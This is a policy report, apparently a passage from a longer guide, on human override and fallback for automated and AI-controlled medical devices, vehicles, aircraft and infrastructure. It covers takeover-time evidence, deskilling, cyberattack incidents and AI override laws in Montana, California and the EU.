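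| Hold the last dose | Dangerously low glucose within an hour or two if the dose was high | Blood pressure may fall within minutes if the dose was high |
| Revert to a preset rate | Often safe overnight, but less so after exercise or during illness | Gains some minutes, but the right dose changes during the operation |
| Hand over to a person | Fails if the alarm doesn't wake anyone | Can work in seconds if an anaesthetist is watching |

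For insulin delivery, the best default is usually a preset rate with a loud alarm, because it can keep the user safe even if nobody responds immediately. An anaesthesia system should also revert to a preset rate, but only while the anaesthetist takes over. The FDA guidance describes a similar device that alerts the user and continues at a predetermined level when it loses its sensor.

Even a preset rate may be too much if the patient has recently had a large dose. The FDA suggests that designers consider limiting the total delivered, including any drug that has not yet taken effect. The person taking over also needs to see how much the patient has received and why the mode changed. Before automatic control resumes, the device should require that person to enter any doses given by hand, or it may give them again.

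A fallback mode starts only when the device detects a fault. A glucose sensor that keeps sending a plausible but false high reading could cause an insulin overdose without triggering the fallback. Closed-loop control can also hide a patient's decline. If a ventilator keeps adding oxygen as the lungs fail, the patient's blood oxygen may look normal until the machine reaches its limit, so the display should show how much oxygen the ventilator is delivering as well as the patient's blood oxygen level.

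An assessor should test both a disconnected sensor and one stuck at a false value, starting at the highest dose the device allows. The total time needed to detect the fault, alert somebody, change the dose and have the change affect the patient must be shorter than the time the fault takes to harm the patient. Trained staff may also be out of practice at dosing by hand, a problem covered in the section on making sure people can use the override.

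### What the rules ask of AI-enabled devices

The FDA closed-loop guidance applies to devices that use machine learning but gives no specific advice on overriding them. Under the guidance, manufacturers should describe the model, how it was trained and whether the training data represent the intended patients. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices likewise focuses on evidence and on telling users about a model's performance and limits.

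Some binding US rules address fallback, whether or not the device uses AI. Insulin pumps that accept commands from a separate controller must maintain safe therapy when the connection fails. Rules like this are easier to enforce than a general promise of human oversight because an assessor can cut the connection and measure what the pump delivers.

US law also exempts some software that only advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The override is the clinician's ability to ignore the advice. That may be enough when there is time to check the advice. But FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to believe automated information without verifying it, and an on-screen explanation doesn't help if the clinician has stopped reading it.

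The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to limit the risks from a single fault in a programmable system. Devices that deliver energy or substances must also prevent or indicate dangerous errors in the amount delivered. These provisions can justify an interlock or a fallback mode, but the Regulation has no general requirement for a manual override.

The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need third-party approval. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For a ventilator, that procedure would have to keep the patient breathing. These oversight requirements are due to apply to medical devices from August 2028, after a delay agreed in 2026. However, in December 2025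 the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the Act's directly applicable requirements. The same change has since been made for machinery, so manufacturers should check the current text.

### When many hospitals lose their computers together

A clinician can take over from one failed device more easily than from a whole ward of them. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair each one in person. A spare computer running the same software offered little protection, which is the same problem as in the common-cause calculation for industrial plants.

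Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the disruption from outside the hospitals, using network scans they had already been running every few hours for a project on ransomware. They compared the day of the outage with the two weeks before and after. Of 2,232 US hospitals with data, 759 (34 per cent) showed disruptions. They identified 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. About 58 per cent of the services whose recovery they timed were back within six hours, while 8 per cent took more than two days.

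These figures do not show how many patients suffered harm. The researchers didn't confirm the disruptions with hospital staff, and most of the data came from hospitals using one brand of health-record software, Epic. CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals* in Becker's Hospital Review. It objected that the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or CrowdStrike software, and had ignored a separate outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

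That is a fair objection to blaming CrowdStrike for all 759 cases. But failed connections to health-record systems rose from an average of six a day to 128, so something clearly disrupted many hospitals at once. The size of the shared failure matters more for judging fallback plans than which company caused it.

Hospitals coped better than one might expect from those numbers. Even badly affected ones kept emergency services running, and most operations were reportedly back to normal by the following Monday, according to HFMA's *Massive CrowdStrike crash poses big issues for hospital and clinic operations* (2024). On the day of the outage, AHA's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that some hospitals had delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Hospitals fell back on paper for patient records, and Mass General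 Brigham, a large Boston health system, has since drawn lessons for its downtime plans (Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*).

Paper procedures may be an adequate fallback for a day, but not for a month. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful cyberattack on a hospital at more than 24 days. Evidence on how such attacks affect patients is mixed. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found no reported increase in deaths after the 2017 attack on English hospitals, but called mortality a crude measure of harm. The attack forced five hospitals to divert emergency patients.

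Diverting patients can also overload the hospitals that receive them. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a study of hospitals near one under cyberattack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, survival with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent during the attack. The study covered few patients, so the true effect could be much smaller. Even so, a hospital's fallback plan should not assume that nearby hospitals have room.

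Hospitals can test their plans with a drill in which a ward treats every networked system as unavailable for a full shift. The ward should count the patients who need a person at the bedside and compare that number with the staff on duty at night. If ten patients need hand ventilation and only six people are available, the ward needs more staff or independently powered backup ventilators.

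## Making sure people can use the override

Even a working override is useful only if someone uses it in time. That person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it, and a better button helps only with the last step.

| Step | How it fails | How the failure shows in a drill |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The alarm is one of dozens, or the person is asleep or looking elsewhere | Nobody reacts, or somebody silences the alarm and carries on |
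| Understand | The message is cryptic, like the Therac-25's "Malfunction 54", or the readings conflict | People react quickly to the wrong problem |
| Decide | Stopping is expensive, or needs a manager's permission | People name the problem correctly and then wait |
| Act | The control is out of reach, unlabelled or too stiff, like the trim wheel on the Ethiopian 737 MAX | Somebody tries the right thing but can't finish it in time |

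### Time available and time required

All four steps have to fit into the time before harm occurs, with something to spare:

time available > time required + margin

American nuclear regulators apply this test before they let a plant count on a manual action in its safety analysis. Suppose a plant proposes that operators will start emergency cooling by hand if the digital protection system fails. Under the guidance in NRC (2016), the plant uses the reactor's expected behavior to calculate how much time the operators would have. It then breaks their task into parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump, and estimates how long each takes. In making this estimate, the plant may rely only on alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the event, and must assume the smallest crew its operating rules allow.

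The margin allows for errors in the estimate and mistakes by the crew. One acceptable method is to set it at the longest time needed to recover from any single plausible mistake. Suppose a crew has 20 minutes and needs 12: one to notice the fault, five to diagnose it, two to choose a procedure and four to carry it out. If the slowest recovery takes five minutes, the total with the margin is 17 minutes and the plan passes. The plan would fail if the crew also had to walk four minutes to a valve that the estimate had left out, because the total would then be 21.

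The plant must then time its crews on a simulator. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available, so fast crews can't make up for a slow one. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely and expect at least two methods of checking the estimate. If crews can't act in time, the plant should consider automating the action. After approval, the plant must keep monitoring performance, because a new procedure or display can slow people down.

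Simulator crews know that something is about to go wrong, so their response times probably understate how long the first step, noticing the problem, takes in real use. Published response times can also go out of date. The NRC warns that the intervals in a 1994 industry standard came from tests with analogue controls and may not be accurate for newer ones. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track such times. A drafter in another industry should copy the method but measure the times again for that industry's own systems.

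### How long drivers need

A driver may have only seconds to take over from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from a takeover request or a hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The mean of 520 group averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 and a range from 0.69 to 19.79. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and so had little reason to hurry.

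Some conditions made drivers much slower:

- Holding a device, such as a phone, added 1.33 seconds on average. At 100 km/h a car covers 37 metres in that time.
- Drivers took about a second longer the first time they had to take over than the second time.
- A purely visual request added 1.41 seconds compared with a sound or a vibration, though few studies tested this.
- Drivers with more time available took 1.35 seconds longer.

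These comparisons are more reliable than the overall average because each comes from experiments that varied only one condition. The average is a poor basis for a time limit because nearly all the studies used simulators, and the averages left out drivers who never responded. The standard deviation also describes differences between groups, but crashes depend on the slowest individual drivers. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish a safe time limit.

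In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and concluded, much as the nuclear regulators did, that the time a car gives its driver to take over should equal the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The studies they compared recommended between 5 and 15 seconds in total. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to make their first deliberate input, and the recommended limit left another 6 seconds. A rule that allowed only the average takeover time would therefore give drivers less than a third of the recommended time.

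Liang and colleagues favour a limit that adapts to the driver and the traffic, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. That could work well, but the car would have to predict which drivers will be slow, and a regulator would find it harder to test than a fixed minimum. Under UN Regulation 157, if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. Ten seconds is reasonable for somebody awake at the wheel, and the automatic stop covers drivers who never respond.

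Evidence from real roads suggests that the danger continues after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in cars with automation that drivers must supervise. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how soon the two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its average low point about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

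This doesn't show that taking over made matters worse, because a car closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect, and nobody knows what the automation would have done. But an acceptance test that ends when the driver touches the pedal would miss the most dangerous moment, so the test should run until the car is clear of the hazard.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without stall protection. The engines and control surfaces still worked, and valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute. By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after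 the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

The crew noticed the disconnection at once. According to the French investigators' 2012 final report, the crew never identified the stall, although the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system rejected the readings as invalid. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. The two co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and the captain was on a rest break when the trouble began.

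This accident shows why a rule should cover takeovers that the automation forces on people, though a single case can't establish how often crews fail in this way. The pilots had not chosen to take over, and the fault that disconnected the autopilot also made the instruments they needed unreliable.

### Practice that automation takes away

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it can't cope. Watching gives people little practice, so their skills fade. Yet they must take over in abnormal situations, which demand more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge also noted that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. The most reliable automation might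 therefore need the greatest investment in training.

Her case rested on reasoning and on experience in process plants. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested part of it with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in automated aircraft. Their physical control of the aircraft was largely intact, though few regularly practised without automated guidance.

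The pilots did worse on tasks that required thinking. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. The researchers also gave them false airspeed readings, as on Air France 447, and switched off the automatic alerts. All 16 remarked that something was wrong and 15 diagnosed it, but 15 also let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots whose minds had wandered more during the session had more trouble.

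The study had no earlier measurements of the same pilots and no comparison group, so it can't show that automation caused the weaknesses. The copilot, who worked for the researchers, also withheld the help that a real colleague would give. The most useful result for planning drills may be that pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest, possibly because their training repeated a few familiar failures.

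In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software for spotting polyps. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without the software, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

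This result is worrying, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity, and the centres' caseload in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients were also slightly younger. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, below the rate before they had it. Since trials usually find that such software raises detection, a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The rate for advanced adenomas hardly changed. Other evidence is mixed, too. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

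If the effect is real, simple forgetting is unlikely to explain it, because the doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to help become less focused and less motivated without it. If so, extra practice would not be enough, and managers would also need to measure unassisted performance and tell staff the results.

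### Automation bias

People can also fail while the automation is still running. Automation bias, which the FDA warns of in clinicians, can lead anyone to follow bad advice or assume all is well because no alarm has sounded. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a guide robot instead of taking a clearly marked exit, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. The result probably overstates how often people would follow the robot in a real fire, because volunteers in a staged emergency may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm.

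Attention also fades when people monitor a system for a long time. A Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 crashed in January 2021 after its autothrottle malfunctioned and the thrust of its two engines became unequal. Htin attributes the crash partly to the pilots having stopped monitoring their engine instruments because the system was usually reliable.

One remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's answer. Htin gives the example of a judge who must write down reasons before seeing a risk score. This slows the work, which is acceptable when sentencing someone or deciding on a loan, but not when a car is about to hit something. Where seconds matter, a clear alarm and a simple action are better.

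### Blame without control

If people are this unreliable as a backup, a law requiring human oversight may protect the manufacturer more than the public. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which discusses Air France 447, compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the rest. When a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened.

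Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 fits the pattern, though not perfectly. An Uber test car failed to classify her correctly while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber faced no criminal charges and settled with the victim's family. The driver neglected a real duty, but Uber had recently cut the staff in each car from two to one, and accident investigators criticised how poorly it supervised its drivers.

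Htin accepts much of this criticism but replies that employers can make oversight work by training operators in how the system fails and giving them displays that show when its output is doubtful. Htin argues that an employer that provides neither should be liable for negligence. The nuclear rules support this reply, because a plant can't rely on its operators until they have shown that they can act in time. Green's own proposal is similar, in that an agency would have to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it.

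The criticism is therefore valid for rules that only require a person to be present, and for cases where the harm happens faster than anyone can respond, as in the first Therac-25 overdose at Tyler.

### What a rule can require

As in the hospital drill, a rule should set staffing levels by the worst credible hour, not counting anyone who has another urgent task. Staff who only monitor the system stop paying attention. Employers can counter this by rotating staff or giving them some of the control tasks to do by hand.

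**Drills without the automation.** Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed and to recover from a full stall. Other industries could run similar drills. Casner and colleagues' results suggest spending more time on diagnosis than on handling the controls, and changing the fault each time. Some drills should be unannounced where that is safe, and the employer should record the slowest result as well as the average. Switching off automation on live equipment is risky, so a simulator or a quiet period is usually better. Running a whole plant by hand needs more preparation, which the section on infrastructure covers.

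**Placement and labelling.** Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop is red, with a yellow background where practicable, and a hand-operated one should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. The label should describe the result, such as "stops conveyor 3", because people can't tell from "emergency" alone what will happen. A newcomer should be able to find the control in poor light, as with car doors.

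**Protection against accidental use.** A hinged cover, a recess or a button that must be pressed twice prevents accidental use but slows deliberate use. An industrial press needs an exposed stop button, because an unwanted stop does little harm and a late one may mean the operator loses a hand. A control that shuts down an aircraft engine in flight should have a guard. In either case, testers should time people using the control with gloves on and include any delay in the time needed to operate the override.

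**Freedom from punishment.** People hesitate to stop a production line if they could lose a bonus or their job over a false alarm. The European Union's 1989 directive on safety at work, 89/391/EEC, protects workers who act against serious and imminent danger, unless they were careless or negligent. But that protection applies only when they can't contact their supervisor. A rule on emergency stops should drop this condition, because calling a supervisor takes time. The rule should judge a stop by what the person knew at that moment, even if there turns out to have been no danger. Inspectors can check the log of past stops and ask what happened to the people who made them. If the log is empty after years of operation, inspectors should ask staff privately whether anyone has been afraid to press the button.

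## Power, water and other infrastructure: returning to manual operation

Power grids and waterworks have to keep supplying people even when operators don't trust the computers that run them. A stop button is of limited use there, so the most important override is a manual fallback. This requires switches and valves that people can work by hand on site, and enough people to reach them in time.

### Where a person can take over

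At a pumping station, the pump and its valves are the field devices. A local controller, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), starts the pump when the water in a tank falls too low. Operators in a control room, often many kilometres away, monitor dozens of stations and send them commands through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. A power grid has the same layers, and its main field devices are circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect lines.

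AI sits above these layers. When it only advises, it might forecast demand or propose a pumping schedule for an operator to accept. When it has direct control, it sends new settings itself.

| Level | How a person takes over | How it fails, and how the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Switch it to advice only, or off, and let the ordinary control program run | Nobody has kept the ordinary program's settings up to date; the plant drifts or oscillates after the change |
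| Control room | Send commands by hand | An attacker or a fault controls the screens; readings don't match the gauges on site |
| Local controller | Turn a selector on the panel from "remote" to "local" | The selector is only an input to a program; the equipment still obeys remote commands |
| Field device | Turn the valve wheel or work the breaker's own mechanism | The valve has seized or the breaker's spring has no stored energy; an exercise reveals it |

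An assessor should be as suspicious of the selector as of the key switch on the Triconex controllers. The assessor should set the selector to "local", send a remote command and check that nothing moves, then turn off the local controller and check that a worker can still operate the equipment.

Running one station by hand is manageable, but running many at once is much harder. In November 2023, hackers reached a controller at a booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the water authority disconnected the controller and ran the station manually.

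### Ukraine: restoring power at the substations

On 23 December 2015, attackers logged in to the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert now published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The alert is based on interviews with staff by a US team, which could not independently review the technical evidence.

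The attackers disconnected 30 substations at one distributor for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. They opened the breakers with the companies' own control software, not with the malware found on the companies' computers. The control software carried out their commands as it would an operator's.

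The attackers also sabotaged the recovery by wiping computers, corrupting the devices that connected substations to the network, and scheduling backup power supplies to switch off. Thousands of fake calls blocked one company's outage hotline.

The control rooms could no longer operate the substations, so the companies sent crews to do it by hand. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, also describes manual work on site. Power returned within hours, but all three companies were still operating under constraints when the US government published its alert two months later.

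CISA advises operators to plan for a control system that is working against safe operation. Many fallback plans cover only a system that has stopped. If crews close a breaker without first blocking remote commands, an attacker can open it again.

Attackers can target manual restoration. In December 2016 attackers cut power at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and staff restored it by hand in little over an hour. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when a fault occurs. If they had succeeded, restoring the power could have damaged the equipment. A manual procedure should therefore include checking that the relays work before anyone closes a breaker.

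### Norsk Hydro: making aluminium without the network

On 19 March 2019, ransomware encrypted computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. The company isolated its plants from the network, switched many of them to manual operation and refused to pay the ransom.

The attack's effect on each plant depended on how much information the plant needed. Smelters, which make much the same metal every day, largely kept going. The division that presses aluminium into profiles for individual customers suffered most because its workers had lost access to their orders. They relied on printouts and on colleagues who remembered older methods. A week after the attack, most of that division was producing at 70 to 80 per cent of normal, but its building-systems unit had almost stopped production.

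Hydro estimated that the attack cost it 550 to 650 million kroner, or roughly 65 to 75 million dollars, in the first half of 2019. That estimate includes lost sales and recovery work, so it is not the cost of manual operation alone, and it doesn't measure how much more Hydro would have lost if its plants had stopped.

### Could a newer site do the same?

The Ukrainian distributors were automated enough for attackers to black out their customers remotely, but they also had breakers that could be operated on site and crews who knew how to operate them. Hydro had machines that could run without the office network. In both cases, much of the fallback was left over from older practices, and a company building a new site has to choose to pay for it.

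The US Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2019 as part of a defence bill. The act set up a pilot programme to study analogue and manual backups for the grid, but did not require utilities to install any.

In a modern digital substation, fibre-optic cables replace many of the copper wires between the breakers and the control panels. The breakers usually still have local controls, but software may run the interlocks that stop someone from closing a breaker onto a line where people are working. Solar farms and large batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronics that switch thousands of times a second. A person can disconnect an inverter but can't do this switching by hand.

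Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than equipment. Suppose a company has to restore 30 substations in three hours, and each takes a crew 45 minutes to reach and 15 minutes to switch back on. One crew can restore three, so the company needs ten crews. If remote control stays unavailable and every substation needs one person around the clock, each substation requires 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The 30 substations would need 126 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

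A rule should therefore set targets for how quickly an operator must restore service by hand and how long it must be able to keep service running that way. An operator could meet the first target with its ordinary repair crews but fail the second within days.

Waterworks have an advantage in manual operation because their tanks store water. If a tank holds 1,000 cubic metres above its minimum level and the town uses 250 an hour, a worker who has filled it can leave the pump off for up to four hours. One person with a van can look after several stations this way.

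### When people are too slow

A grid has no comparable reserve of time. Generators and customers have to stay in balance from second to second, and when a power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current starts to fall. Its initial rate is approximately:

rate of fall = f × ΔP / 2H

Here f is the normal frequency, 50 hertz in Europe, and ΔP is the lost generation as a share of the running machines' capacity. H measures inertia as the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output.

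If the grid loses 5 per cent of its generation and the inertia constant H is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by about 0.31 hertz a second. Without any automatic response, it would drop from 50 to 49 hertz in 3.2 seconds, and at 49 hertz grids in continental Europe begin cutting off customers automatically. If H is only 2 seconds, because inverters have replaced many of the spinning machines, the time halves to 1.6 seconds. No control-room operator can diagnose the problem and act that quickly.

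In such cases, the fallback has to be simpler automation. Turbine governors raise the turbines' output when the grid frequency falls, and relays disconnect some customers if it falls too far. Neither needs AI or a link to the control room. Similarly, a float switch at a waterworks starts a pump when the tank runs low.

In 2018, Google reported that AI was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Operators could end AI control at any time, and conventional rule-based controls would take over. Falling back was safe but gave up the AI's savings, which averaged about 30 per cent of the cooling energy. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of conditions than would have saved the most energy.

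That restriction matters because the simpler fallback system has to take over the plant in whatever state the AI has left it. An AI might save money by letting tanks run almost empty or by loading power lines close to their limits. The fallback could then take over in a condition it can't recover from, much as the Ethiopian Airlines crew cut off the trim motor when the stabiliser was already too far out of position. A rule should confine the AI to conditions the fallback can handle, and an assessor should test the handover at the edge of that range.

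*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes matching human oversight to the task. AI would balance a grid in milliseconds without human involvement, people would supervise steady operation, and a person would have to approve any network reconfiguration by the AI to restore service. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. The division is sensible, but the paper argues for it without testing it. It also depends on a plant being able to switch between these arrangements under stress, which only an exercise can show.

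### Montana: from a working fallback to a document

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required any organisation using AI to control critical infrastructure to "ensure the capability to disable the artificial intelligence system's control" and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Each year, the organisation would also have had to review and test a policy for keeping the facility running without the AI.

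Legislators removed both duties before the bill became the Right to Compute Act in April 2025. Under the provision now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the deployer "shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The section also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently an error for ISO/IEC 42001. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

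Montana therefore requires only a plan, which the operator may write after the AI has taken control. The section does not require anyone to test the plan or to be able to switch the AI off.

Even this duty may not cover much equipment. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies it only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. Other American proposals use the phrase for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so a utility could argue that opening a valve doesn't count.

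Summaries of the Act are often misleading. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill as "requiring shutdowns". In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault, who support such laws, cite Montana's as an example of pairing the right to compute with risk policies and human oversight, but the enacted text does not require human oversight. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* correctly explains that the shutdown requirement was dropped.

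The Act could also make a stricter rule harder to adopt. It requires government restrictions on the lawful use of computers to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The original bill listed returning infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the final version lists only ensuring that the facility develops a risk policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could still uphold an override requirement, but the government might have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

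Local officials in Montana are already unsure what the state's Right to Compute Act lets them do. *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reports that the chair of one county commission said so about a proposed data centre. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) reports that an AI company relied on the Act in November 2026 to challenge Missoula's ban on data centres. The case should help show how much weight courts give the Act.

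Most attempts to copy it have stalled. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that New Hampshire's bill did not become law, and Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reports that Idaho's failed in committee. Bills in Ohio and South Carolina include the risk-policy duty, and the Ohio Legislature's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* had reached a House committee by March 2026. ALEC, an association of conservative state legislators and businesses, offers other states a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, that omits the infrastructure duty.

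### California: approving what the AI wants to do

California's SB 833, as last amended, would instead have required human oversight when state agencies used AI to run critical infrastructure. A person would have had to monitor the system in real time and approve each plan or action before the AI carried it out, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025). If staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive", periodic reviews could have replaced it.

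That exception could easily have become normal practice. An AI that adjusts one pumping station every five minutes proposes 288 actions a day. Approving them at two minutes each takes 9.6 hours. Ten stations would need four people on duty at all times to approve actions, and people who approve hundreds of routine actions soon stop checking them. Limiting approval to rare actions with serious consequences, such as cutting off a district, would have made the requirement more realistic.

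The bill required a procedure, but not a physical control or the ability to run without AI. It also left out private utilities and local water districts, which supply most Californians.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) reports that the bill passed the Senate 37–0 and that industry objected mainly to incident reporting, which the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to remove. Cost remained a problem, as the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that agencies might together spend tens of millions of dollars a year. The state's emergency office alone expected to need six more staff, at $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that, including software and training. The bill stalled in August 2025, and CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows that a committee held it again on 13 August 2026, shortly before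 the two-year session ended.

McNerney tried again with SB 1011, which would have required electricity and gas utilities to let qualified staff override or modify automated decisions, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026). This requirement is closer to a manual override, though software could still carry the command. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the Senate moved the bill to the inactive file in May 2026 at McNerney's request.

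### Official guidance and "safety brakes"

In December 2025 CISA and partner agencies in six other countries issued sound but voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, not to let large language models make those decisions, to design the AI so that it can fail without disrupting critical operations, and to include AI failures in their emergency plans. It also warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need in an outage.

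Microsoft had gone further in May 2023 with a policy blueprint that called for laws requiring "safety brakes" on AI that controls infrastructure such as grids and water systems. The blueprint compared them to the brakes in lifts and trains. Operators would have had to test the brakes regularly and run the AI only in licensed data centres. That September two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, used the phrase in an outline for AI legislation, but mostly for notifying people and giving them a human review of decisions. Congress did not enact the outline.

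The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that it classifies AI safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply as high-risk but does not ban fully automated operation. The oversight duties described for medical devices, including a means of halting the system, are due to apply to these uses from December 2027.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it demands |
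|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 as introduced | Replaced before enactment | A working ability to return to human control, and a tested fallback; no particular hardware |
| Montana Right to Compute Act | In force | A plan |
| California SB 833 | Not enacted | A procedure for monitoring and approval |
| California SB 1011 | Not enacted | An ability to override decisions, by any means |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Voluntary | Procedures and design advice |
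| Microsoft's "safety brakes" | Not enacted | A tested ability to slow or stop the AI |
| EU AI Act | Oversight duties due in December 2027 | A means of halting the system, possibly through software |

None of these measures requires a hardwired control. A drafter who wants one could mandate a local selector that physically disconnects remote commands, along with the test described earlier.

EOP-008, an older North American grid reliability standard, offers a model for testing. It requires major grid control centres to have a backup that can take over within two hours, and to demonstrate this every year by running on the backup for at least two hours. But the backup may run the same software as the main centre, so a similar rule for AI should require a fallback that works without the AI and its data.

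### Paying for manual operation and practising it

A utility must pay every year to keep the ability to operate by hand, though it may never need it. Suppose it spends $1.5 million a year on extra crews, spare parts and exercises, and that this would cut an outage affecting 225,000 customers from 48 hours to three. If each hour without power costs a customer $5 on average, the shorter outage would save customers about $51 million. The savings would exceed the spending if such an outage occurred more often than about once in 34 years.

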